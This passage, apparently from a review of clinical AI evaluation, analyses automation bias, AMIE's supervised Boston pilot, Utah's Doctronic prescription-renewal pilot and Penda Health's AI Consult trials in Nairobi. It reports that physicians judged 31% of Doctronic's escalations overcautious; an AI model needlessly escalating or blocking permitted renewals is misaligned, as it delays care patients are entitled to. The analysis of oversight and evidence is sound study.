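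*Black Box Warning* draws on aviation, where autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because pilots became complacent. It also cites a study of automated heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. Clinicians rejected the other three quarters, far more than the third of bad drafts that physicians caught in Biro's simulation. A heart tracing is quick to check if the reader knows what to look for. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more as output becomes harder to verify, so ease of checking may matter as much as how often errors occur.

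None of the experiments on language models described above tested rarity directly, and in all of them errors were common.

| Experiment | Source of the suggestions | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, as summarised by PcMED Project | AI drafts, model not named | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Trial of trained physicians in Pakistan | ChatGPT-4o, with planted errors | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Accuracy cues (Qazi and colleagues) | ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors | 3 of 6 (50%) |
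| Simulated copilot (Cusacovich and colleagues) | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, own errors | 51 of 140 (36%) |

In the evaluation of the Nairobi system, by comparison, 3.4% of responses contained invented or inaccurate content. If rarity makes reviewers less alert, they will perform worse in a clinic than in these experiments. To test this directly, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same bad drafts, mixed with enough good ones that one draft in five is bad for one group and one in 100 for the other. The test would be laborious, because reviewers in the second group would have to read 5,000 drafts to see 50 bad ones.

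Even if the argument is right, better models aren't necessarily more dangerous. If 7 in 100 drafts are unsafe and reviewers catch 35% of them, about 4.6 unsafe messages go out. If only 1 in 100 is unsafe, 0.9 go out even when bored reviewers catch just 10%, so patients are much safer. But reviewing becomes far less efficient. At 30 seconds a draft, the first group stops one unsafe message for about every 20 minutes of reading, while the second needs more than eight hours to stop one.

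The argument also applies to testing clinicians on known errors before the software goes live. If clinicians know they are being tested, or see an error every few minutes, they will catch more errors than they would in routine work. A hospital would get a more accurate figure by occasionally inserting a bad draft into the normal workload over several months, with the software set to block the draft if a clinician tries to send it.

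## Small supervised pilots with real patients

In a pilot with real patients, nobody knows in advance where the errors are, so it lacks the main advantage of the experiments on reviewers. But it can show, for example, whether patients finish the conversation, what they bring up that no scenario writer thought of, and whether a supervisor finds a reason to interrupt. Two recent pilots took different approaches to supervision. A clinic in Boston had a physician watch every conversation from start to finish, while Utah and a company agreed on a plan to withdraw the physician in steps.

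### An interview before the appointment

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's system for medical interviews, at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. AMIE's guardrailed version, g-AMIE, had interviewed only actors. Google's parent company funded the study, which ran from April to November 2025. AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the other 50, because replies had become slow. Newer models now perform better than both.

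Each patient went through the same steps.

1. Clinic staff decided that the patient didn't need emergency care. A research coordinator then checked the other criteria and invited the patient, who received $25 for taking part (later $50, because recruitment was slow).
2. Up to five days before the appointment, the patient opened a text chat with AMIE on a computer and shared the screen over a video call. One of seven specially trained internists watched, with camera and microphone off.
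3. AMIE asked about the main complaint and chose further questions to narrow down its list of possible diagnoses. It summarised what the patient had told it and invited corrections. Only then did it present possible diagnoses and, if the patient asked, next steps to discuss with the doctor.
4. As soon as the chat ended, the supervising physician spoke with the patient on the same call, answered questions and corrected any errors.
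5. Research staff sent the transcript and an automatic summary to the clinician who would see the patient. This was never the supervisor.
6. Eight weeks after the appointment, three internists read the patient's records to establish the final diagnosis. A panel of physicians also rated the conversations.

This is live supervision, backed by the debrief and the treating clinician. The supervisor had to interrupt the chat if any of four stop criteria applied: an immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else, significant distress related to the AI, potential for clinical harm, or the patient's request to end the session. The third criterion is broad and depends on the supervisor's judgement.

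The researchers also paused after the first ten patients, as planned from the start, and read all the transcripts to check that supervision was working. They then continued without changing the protocol.

### Who could not take part

The exclusions were sensible precautions for a first study, but each of them narrows what the result covers.

- *Emergencies.* Triage staff had already sent these patients elsewhere, and nobody in the study went on to emergency care. The study therefore can't show whether AMIE would recognise a real patient's heart attack.
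- *Mental health complaints.* The team left these out because nobody had validated AMIE for them. This also removed the patients most likely to meet the first stop criterion.
- *Pregnancy.* The hospital's ethics board imposed this limit. Pregnancy changes what abdominal pain may mean and which drugs are safe, so the result doesn't carry over to pregnant patients.
- *Phone-only access.* Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer so that the supervisor could see the screen. Over half of the clinic's urgent care visits were by people over 60, but about half of the participants were under 50. A later version without screen sharing would reach patients on whom nobody has tested the system.
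- *Other limits.* Participants had one main complaint, spoke English as their primary language, and were already registered with the practice and its online portal. AMIE didn't have to deal with a new patient who had three problems and needed an interpreter.

The screening also missed two of the 114 patients who started a chat. One met an exclusion criterion related to pregnancy, the other a criterion related to mental health. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the clinic's records differed from what the patient wanted to talk about. Brodeur and colleagues count these two as exclusions, separately from safety stops. A clinic that screens patients by booking reason should expect to miss some who meet exclusion criteria, and would need a supervisor or an escalation route for them.

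### No stops, but some errors

Of the 114 patients, 100 finished the conversation. Of the other 14, two were excluded, seven dropped out because of protocol deviations or technical trouble on their side, and five dropped out because the system failed. The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 conversations.

The supervisors did speak up three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient didn't have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's claim that the patient had yet to have an operation that had already taken place. None of the three counts as a stop, but the first two concern urgency, which the most dangerous drafts in Chen and colleagues' study also got wrong. If we count any remark as an intervention, the rate was 3 in 100, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The real number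 of errors is probably higher, because the form that supervisors filled in afterwards covered interruptions and their type, and may have missed small mistakes.

The panel of physicians found other gaps. They rated AMIE's questions as inadequate on past illnesses in two conversations, on family history in four and on medication in one. Most of their ratings were favourable, often very favourable.

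AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases and put it first in 55. In the other ten cases, the patient left the chat with a list that lacked the right condition. These omissions aren't necessarily a fault, since AMIE couldn't examine anyone or see their records. But a supervisor could hardly have known to stop these chats, because the diagnosis sometimes emerged only from later tests. AMIE's confidence wouldn't have served as a warning either, because it rose during conversations whether or not the diagnosis was right.

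The treating clinician was the last safeguard, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians reported having had no chance to read AMIE's material before the appointment. In the other 44, they found it helpful 75% of the time and somewhat harmful once. Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after the chat. These findings measure usefulness and acceptance, and they cannot rule out that AMIE gives dangerous advice to one patient in 200.

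No supervisor stopped a conversation, which Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, present as evidence of conversational safety. This evidence covers only a narrow group of patients, and they acknowledge that the study had no control group. Because every conversation had a supervisor, the study can't show whether supervision reduced harm. It also didn't test how quickly or reliably supervisors would stop a conversation, since none did. Brodeur and colleagues add that patients knew a physician was watching, which may have discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online.

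### What zero in 100 rules out

Suppose each conversation has the same chance *p* of a serious event, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no event in *n* conversations is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no event is seen, the usual upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would make that result even less likely. For 100 conversations, (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 2.95%. For small rates, the limit is approximately 3/*n*, a common rule of thumb, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

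| Cases without an event | Highest rate still compatible | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Boston patients before the safety pause |
| 50 | 5.8% | Boston patients per Gemini model |
| 100 | 3.0% | The whole Boston study |
| 250 | 1.2% | First batch of reviews in Utah, if clean |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Needed to rule out more than 1 in 1,000 |

The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. If all those patients had used AMIE, a rate of 3% would have meant about 43 conversations that a supervisor ought to stop. The true rate may be far lower. A study of this size would find no such conversations nine times in ten if the rate were 1 in 1,000, and more than a third of the time if it were 1 in 100, so finding none hardly distinguishes between the two rates.

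The calculation also assumes that supervisors notice every event. If they notice half, the limit for the Boston study doubles to about 6%. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 conversations with no events, or about 4,700 with one event. At the pace of the Boston study, one clinic would take 17 to 20 years to supervise 3,000 conversations, so only a larger study at many sites could establish that limit while the model was still in use.

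The sample size was still reasonable for a feasibility study. The team chose it because the clinic could manage that many patients and earlier studies with actors were about as large. The study showed that the arrangement works in a busy clinic, and it would probably have exposed a system that failed one patient in ten.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's pilot covers a narrower task and specifies how review should be reduced. A 2024 state law lets the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025 the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a New York telehealth company, allowing its AI to renew prescriptions. The office published the text as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement suspends enforcement of certain licensing and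 telehealth rules but leaves injured patients free to sue. The service opened around the start of 2026.

A patient confirms their identity and that they are in Utah, then names the drug they want renewed. The software checks the earlier prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug still works. If it finds no problem, it recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the fee was $4 and 190 common drugs were eligible, with no injectables and no drugs for pain or ADHD. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the eligible drugs include psychiatric drugs and birth control. The software may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

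The Utah Department of Commerce's letter *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out the conditions for escalation and three phases of physician review. The AI must pass a case to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any time. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them. In the third, physicians check only a random sample.

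Published accounts disagree about how many renewals physicians check before the first phase ends. Healthesystems gives the first 250 patients, followed by 1,000 patients whose renewals physicians review afterwards. Medical Economics (2026) and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* give 250 renewals in each drug class, and Dinsmore adds that physicians then check a sample of about 10%. If the threshold is 250 patients in total, physicians will have seen little more than one renewal per drug on average, and may have seen none for some drugs. If it is 250 per class, a dozen classes would mean 3,000 reviews, but finding no errors in a class would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 1.2% in that class.

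A 10% sample can also easily miss dangerous errors. If a software fault led to five dangerous renewals, the sample would include at least one of them only about 41% of the time.

### What the first months in Utah showed

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most in cases where the AI and a physician disagreed. An outside red team found weaknesses that a patient could deliberately exploit, though the office considered harm to typical users unlikely. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

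Results from the first five months came out in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

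For every 1,000 requests, this works out as follows.

| What the AI did | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information first |
| Escalated to a physician (280) | 193 | 87 found it overcautious |

The 65 matter most because in the third phase most of those prescriptions would go straight to the pharmacy. Many would have been harmless, and a busy family doctor might have renewed some of them without asking for anything, so they can't be counted as 65 injuries, or even 65 errors. The figures don't include how often the missing information changed the decision, which would have been the most direct evidence of the review's value.

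Fierce Healthcare also reports a more favourable figure. Either the first or a second physician found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. But the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had hesitated, so the extra review could only raise the agreement rate. A fair check would also have sent a second physician some of the renewals the first had approved.

Other reasons for caution are that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since begun an independent review. The reviewers judged each case on the information that the AI had collected, so they would not have learned of a symptom it never asked about. They may also have been inclined to accept a recommendation already on the screen, as in the experiments on automation bias. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but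 Doctronic might not learn of every case. A patient whose kidneys deteriorate over a 90-day supply may well go to a hospital where the staff don't know about the pilot.

Before launch, the company told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This evidence is even weaker because it comes from the company's own study of a different task.

### The argument over suspending it

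On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned of the pilot only after it began. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which somebody reassesses the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who comes for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash that the drug may have caused.

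The state refused the next day. Its main reason was that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the program already met the standard of care. This is a fair answer about the first phase, at least if the review is careful, but it doesn't address the board's objection to the later phases, in which a physician no longer reviews every renewal.

Doctronic reasonably counters in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, an AI that asks every patient about side effects may be more thorough than ordinary care. Patients who can't get an appointment may also stop taking their medicine without it. Settling the dispute would require knowing how often ordinary renewals and the AI's renewals go wrong, and neither side has those figures. Comparing the AI with an ideal consultation, or with no renewal at all, would bias the result.

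A separate problem, which Michelle Mello of Stanford raised in a commentary summarised by TechTarget, is that a vendor may be able to change a system substantially once it is in place without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it overcautious. That might improve access, but the 91% figure applies to the system before any such tuning, and the count of reviewed renewals should restart afterwards.

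By October 2026, physicians were still approving every recommendation in the pilot, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. It is unclear whether this is because there have been too few requests or because the state wants more evidence. The agreement expires in late October unless the state extends it, which it can do once, for up to a year.

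The state has since approved a second renewal pilot, with August AI. According to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), officials added outside evaluators, better links to patients' health records, clearer accountability for the company and a formula for sorting drugs by risk. Each addition addresses a criticism of the first pilot, with Doctronic, which suggests that the state took the criticism seriously even though it refused to suspend that pilot.

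### Doctors and a model sharing a chat

Some services routinely put the model and the clinician in the same patient chat. Brodeur and colleagues describe one such service, in which Mo, a chatbot from the French health insurer Alan, answers patients on a health advice line. A physician has to rate each reply within 15 minutes.

If patients can read a reply before the physician has rated it, the arrangement falls somewhere between live supervision and later review. A correction after fifteen minutes is soon enough for advice about a tablet to take at bedtime, but it may be too late for someone with a bleed around the brain whom the chatbot has told to lie down. The rating also protects patients only if someone writes to them when a reply is rated badly.

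A service with 200 conversations a day and eight replies in each would produce 1,600 replies to rate, which would take a physician about nine hours at 20 seconds per reply. The service would get a rating for every reply under real conditions and would pass 3,000 rated replies in two days. However, replies within one conversation aren't independent, and a quick rating can miss what a reply left out.

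Brodeur and colleagues summarise the published evaluation of the service as finding it feasible and generally safe, with few safety interventions. Little harm was seen, but like the absence of stops in Boston, the low intervention rate could mean either that the replies were good or that the raters were inattentive.

### Deciding whether to expand

Before a pilot starts, someone should write down what result would justify expanding it. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on the project will tend to interpret its results as encouraging.

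The Boston team registered its outcomes in advance, defined the four stop criteria, planned the pause after ten patients and set enrolment to end at 100 completed conversations. These rules governed individual conversations and the size of the study, but Brodeur and colleagues report no number of stops that would have ended the project, or that would have been low enough to justify relaxing supervision. They don't propose relaxing it yet, and call for larger trials with close human involvement.

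Utah needed such a number more, because its plan removes a safeguard. The state's letter requires "consistent safety" before the second phase but gives no figure for it. National Law Review lists what Doctronic has to measure, including physician review, patient satisfaction and time to renewal. Satisfaction and time to renewal can show that patients like the service and get their tablets sooner, but they shouldn't count towards a decision to stop checking prescriptions.

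A usable criterion would start from the rate of dangerous renewals the state will accept for each group of drugs. The limit could be fairly loose for a hay fever tablet, but might be 1 in 1,000 for a drug that needs regular blood tests. Showing that the system meets that stricter limit would take 3,000 reviewed renewals without a dangerous one, 12 times the 250 in the published accounts. The criterion should also require reviewers to have caught a stated share of planted errors. If the model or approval threshold changes, the system should return to full review, and people the company doesn't pay should make the decision.

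Utah could also use the second phase to measure what physician review achieves when it happens before a prescription is sent. Few hospitals could stop this review for a test, but Utah already plans to withdraw it. The state could randomly assign half of renewals to approval beforehand and half to review soon afterwards, then contact every patient when their supply runs out. At the rates from the first five months, each 1,000 requests in the second group would include about 65 patients who received a drug when a physician would have wanted more information first. Comparing their outcomes with those of similar patients whose prescriptions a physician had held back would show how much harm the review had been preventing.

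## Randomised trials in clinics

The pilots in Boston and Utah had no comparison group, so they couldn't show whether the model helped or harmed patients. Penda Health, a chain of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, ran two studies with comparison groups in 2025, testing a tool called AI Consult. Doctors judged that the tool had improved the clinics' records, but neither study found a clear difference in how patients fared.

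### A model that checks the clinician

Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, mostly through clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes several attempts to support them. In 2019 and 2020 Penda built fixed decision trees into its record system. Adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, but the trees covered only some common conditions.

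The first version of AI Consult, in February 2024, gave clinical officers a button for requesting feedback from a language model. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe responses, but officers used the button in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) studied this period in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, using usage data and information from 42 staff. Clinical officers saw the tool as an aid that did not reduce their autonomy.

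The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically rather than at the press of a button. When an officer finishes a field such as the patient's complaint, the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

- *Green* means no concerns and appears as a tick.
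- *Yellow* means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- *Red* means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up, which the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the officer decides whether to change the plan. The patient never sees the model's text. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate. She listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

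In Groningen, clinicians reviewed drafts written by a model. At Penda, the model reviews the clinician's plan, and the clinician then decides whether its alerts are correct. The clinician can therefore make a mistake by following a wrong alert or by dismissing a correct one.

Clinicians are more likely to dismiss alerts when they get too many. In testing, missing details in patients' histories triggered red pop-ups so often that Penda relaxed the threshold. An early design also had no green tick, so officers waited in case an alert was coming.

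The tick solved that problem but could give false reassurance. In the 2025 study, independent physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green, and a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where its last response on diagnosis was green. Error rates were considerably higher after a red response, so the colours were of some use in identifying treatment and diagnostic errors. They were almost no use in identifying errors in the choice of tests, which physicians found in 29% of visits left in red and 31% of those left in green.

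### The 2025 study

Penda introduced the second version to half of its clinicians from 30 January to 18 April 2025, choosing them at random within each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report comparing 39,849 visits, though their counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. The tool showed its responses to 57 clinicians and ran in silent mode for the other 49, which let the researchers see which alerts would have appeared.

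To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group a visit belonged to. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main study period, from March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

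These are relative reductions. The paper's figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, and a diagnostic error in about 35% without it and 29% with it.

The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two physicians scored the same visit, kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, which is low even compared with the agreement among the OpenAI clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies. This disagreement is unlikely to have produced the result, because the raters didn't know who had used the tool. It would more likely make a real difference harder to detect.

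A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the written record. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end. If two clinicians both asked about allergies but only one wrote down the answer, because the tool prompted her, she would get a better score for the same care. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where this effect should be strongest. More complete notes are less likely to explain why raters also found fewer wrong medicines in the group with the tool.

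OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* notes that the paper appeared as a preprint, before peer review. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models grade the visits, and these grades showed larger reductions in treatment errors, of 19% and 22%. The researchers concede that this may be because a language model had already checked the same notes during the visit. An officer who writes notes to pass one model's check will probably also get good grades from another model.

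### Getting clinicians to respond to alerts

In the first month, the tool made little difference to what clinicians did. Penda tracked a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on at least one topic was red. The rate began at 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts.

Managers watched clinicians at work and found that responses arrived too slowly because so many clinics were using the system at once. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Engineers cut the average response time to below three seconds, and managers coached staff to write their notes during the visit.

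From March, respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and gave weekly coaching. Managers told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their peers' rates. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards. Clinicians also began to avoid alerts in advance, as the share of visits in which the first response on at least one topic was red fell from 45% to 35%.

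These results suggest that the way a clinic manages a tool affects how many errors the tool prevents. But Penda introduced coaching for every clinician who had the tool, just after making the software faster and improving the prompts. If only half of those clinicians had received coaching, the study could have separated its effect from the effects of those changes.

The ranking is risky because it rewards clinicians for agreeing with the model even when the model is wrong. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Prescribing injections sounds reasonable in that case, but it would have worsened the clinician's rank. A clinic that copies the measure should have someone check a sample of dismissed alerts, so that staff aren't ranked lower for correcting the model.

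The tool probably also made visits longer. Clinicians who had it spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. All 36 clinicians who answered a survey about the tool said it improved their care, but another 21 with access didn't answer.

### Two deaths and twelve safety reports

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool and five about the rest. The reports included one death in each group.

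In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died. The model had produced several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs, but it was running in silent mode, so the clinician couldn't see them. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model had recommended oxygen in several red alerts.

Sofi, in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, writes that multiple red alerts were ignored in one of these cases. Korom and colleagues are less certain, because the infant died early in the first month, when red alerts didn't always appear properly and the software did not yet record whether anyone had acknowledged them. The clinician may therefore never have seen the alerts. Coaching or a second person who follows up could address ignored alerts,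 but a failure to display them is a software fault that testing should find.

The reviewers concluded that the tool's advice had not actively caused harm in any of the 12 cases. In three of them, the tool had failed to suggest something safer, including one in which a patient in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have had. Like Doctronic's reports in Utah, the 12 cases do not include any harm that staff never heard about.

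### The 2026 trial

Four days after the first study ended, a larger team began a trial in the same network and followed patients more closely. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The cluster-randomised trial assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it, with each officer and their patients as a cluster. It enrolled 9,691 patients from 22 April to 16 July 2025 and used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o.

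The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned care at a higher level, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two Kenyan family physicians, who also didn't know the group, then judged each reported event independently, and a third settled disagreements the two couldn't resolve.

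Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't establish whether the tool had an effect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, which is a larger effect than most useful tools will have.

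Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, but in the discussion they warn that finding no difference isn't evidence of equal safety. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 in the group without it. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but this time the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, which is compatible with anything from odds 70% lower to odds nearly twice as high. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

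An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. Monitoring also found that a configuration error had given some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult, affecting 45 visits before the team corrected it.

### How the crude and adjusted results can disagree

The tool looks slightly worse in the raw percentages, with about 1.5 more failures per 1,000 patients, but better in the adjusted analysis, with about five fewer. This can happen when the groups contain different proportions of patients from clinics with different failure rates, as these invented figures show.

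| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 failed (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 failed (4.0%) |
| Clinic with milder cases | 8 of 1,000 failed (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 failed (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 failed (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 failed (1.8%) |

Patients with the tool do better in each clinic. They do worse overall only because most of them attended the clinic where failure is more common. An adjusted analysis removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic.

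The real trial was unbalanced in this way. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 with it and 585 without. With only six or seven officers per clinic on average, chance could easily put most of a clinic's patients in one group. Assigning half of the officers at each clinic to use the tool, as Penda did in the 2025 study, would have made this less likely.

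Differences between clinics are probably a large part of the explanation, but the article does not report failure rates by clinic, so readers cannot confirm this. The adjusted result is the fairer of the two and came from the planned analysis. However, it depends on a statistical model and fewer than 200 failures, so it deserves less confidence than a clear difference in the raw counts would.

The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these results are not independent confirmations. The statistical model that produced them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, as is usual when individual clinics have few events.

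### What clinicians did with good and bad advice

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, 11 of them clearly so.

| | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or inappropriate advice (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |
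| All other advice (958) | 186 (19%) | 557 (58%) | 215 (22%) |
| Decisions that the experts found justified | 180 of 195 (92%) | 86 of 573 (15%) | 18 of 232 (8%) |

Officers rejected bad advice more often than other advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But they followed 25 of the 42 bad alerts at least in part, and they fully followed bad advice about as often as other advice. These rates are rough because there were only 42 bad alerts, but they are consistent with the simulated tests, in which reviewers also let many errors through.

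The experts judged that 71.6% of officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. In 701 of these 716 decisions, officers followed the advice only partly or not at all, so the figure does not indicate widespread automation bias. Officers completely rejected 17 pieces of bad advice and 215 pieces that the experts considered acceptable or neutral.

At face value, this means the officers' final say blocked far more good advice than bad. But the counts don't reflect severity, and one rejected alert could have contained a dangerous dose. Officers may also have had unrecorded reasons, such as a patient being unable to pay for a test.

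The experts' standard for judging rejections is also puzzling. They considered only 18 of the 232 outright rejections justified, although they had rated the advice unsafe or inappropriate in 17 of the 232. Either they accepted almost no other reason for rejecting an alert, or they faulted some officers for rejecting bad advice. An expert who reads the model's advice first may come to treat it as the correct plan, much as the oncologists who edited GPT-4's drafts did.

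The review covered only red alerts, so its count of 42 bad alerts leaves out any dangerous plan that received a green tick. To find those plans, the physicians would have needed to read a sample of visits with green ticks.

### Why better records need not mean healthier patients

The experts also graded the records of 2,000 visits in the 2026 trial. Officers with the tool had about 70% higher odds of a better rating on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. These ratings are *process measures*, which describe what clinicians did or wrote down, whereas treatment failure is a *patient outcome*. For several reasons, process measures could improve without a visible change in patient outcomes.

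Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover regardless of what the officer writes. In the 2025 study, about half of all visits had a treatment error by the raters' standard, but only around 4% of the patients who answered a follow-up call were not feeling better after about a week, so most of those errors can't have mattered much to recovery in that time.

If a tool prevented treatment errors in 70 of every 1,000 visits, roughly what the 2025 study found, and one in 50 of those errors would have led to treatment failure, it would prevent 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting a fall from 20 to 18.6 failures per 1,000 would take about 150,000 patients in each group. According to WEMU, Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, says that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

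The short follow-up is another reason. An infant with an unnoticed heart defect may seem well two weeks later, so a trial like this one might record no failure even if an alert would have changed the child's life. Better control of blood pressure or diabetes also takes longer than 14 days to prevent harm.

Patients' own accounts can even make worse care look better. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably expect a prescription and leave satisfied when they get one. A clinic that relied on such figures could favour a tool that leads to unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions.

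A less favourable explanation for the higher grades is that the notes improved more than the care. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in antibiotic use for fever, in new diagnoses of high blood pressure or in how often officers started treating it. These comparisons used smaller groups, so they could have missed modest effects. But they measured specific decisions, so the lack of a clear difference is a reason for caution about the grades.

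Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents. This is evidence that the model is useful, but the 4 cents excludes the cost of building the software and coaching the staff.

### How the authors and others read the result

The researchers stress that Penda already had regular audits, peer review and feedback, which left the tool less room to help than it might have had elsewhere. They also note that officers in the same clinic could pass on what they had learned from the tool, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The 2025 study may have shrunk it further if some officers in the comparison group had used AI Consult until four days earlier, because they would have kept any habits it had taught them.

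Accounts of the trial differ more in emphasis than in fact. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* leads with the process measures. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Takeaway*, describes the same trial as showing no benefit over standard care and concludes that a capable model doesn't guarantee a clinical benefit. Both descriptions have some basis, but the trial's main result was inconclusive. The university's headline omits this, and "no benefit" overstates what the trial could rule out.

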